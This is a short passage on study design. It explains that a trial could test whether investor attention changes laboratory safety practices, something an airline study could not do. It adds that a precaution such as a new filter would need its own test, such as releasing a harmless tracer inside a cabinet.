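Such a trial would measure whether an investor's attention changes safety practices in the laboratory, which the airline study could not do. To find out how many accidents a precaution such as a new filter prevents, researchers would also have to test the precaution itself, for example by releasing a harmless tracer inside a cabinet and measuring how much gets out.
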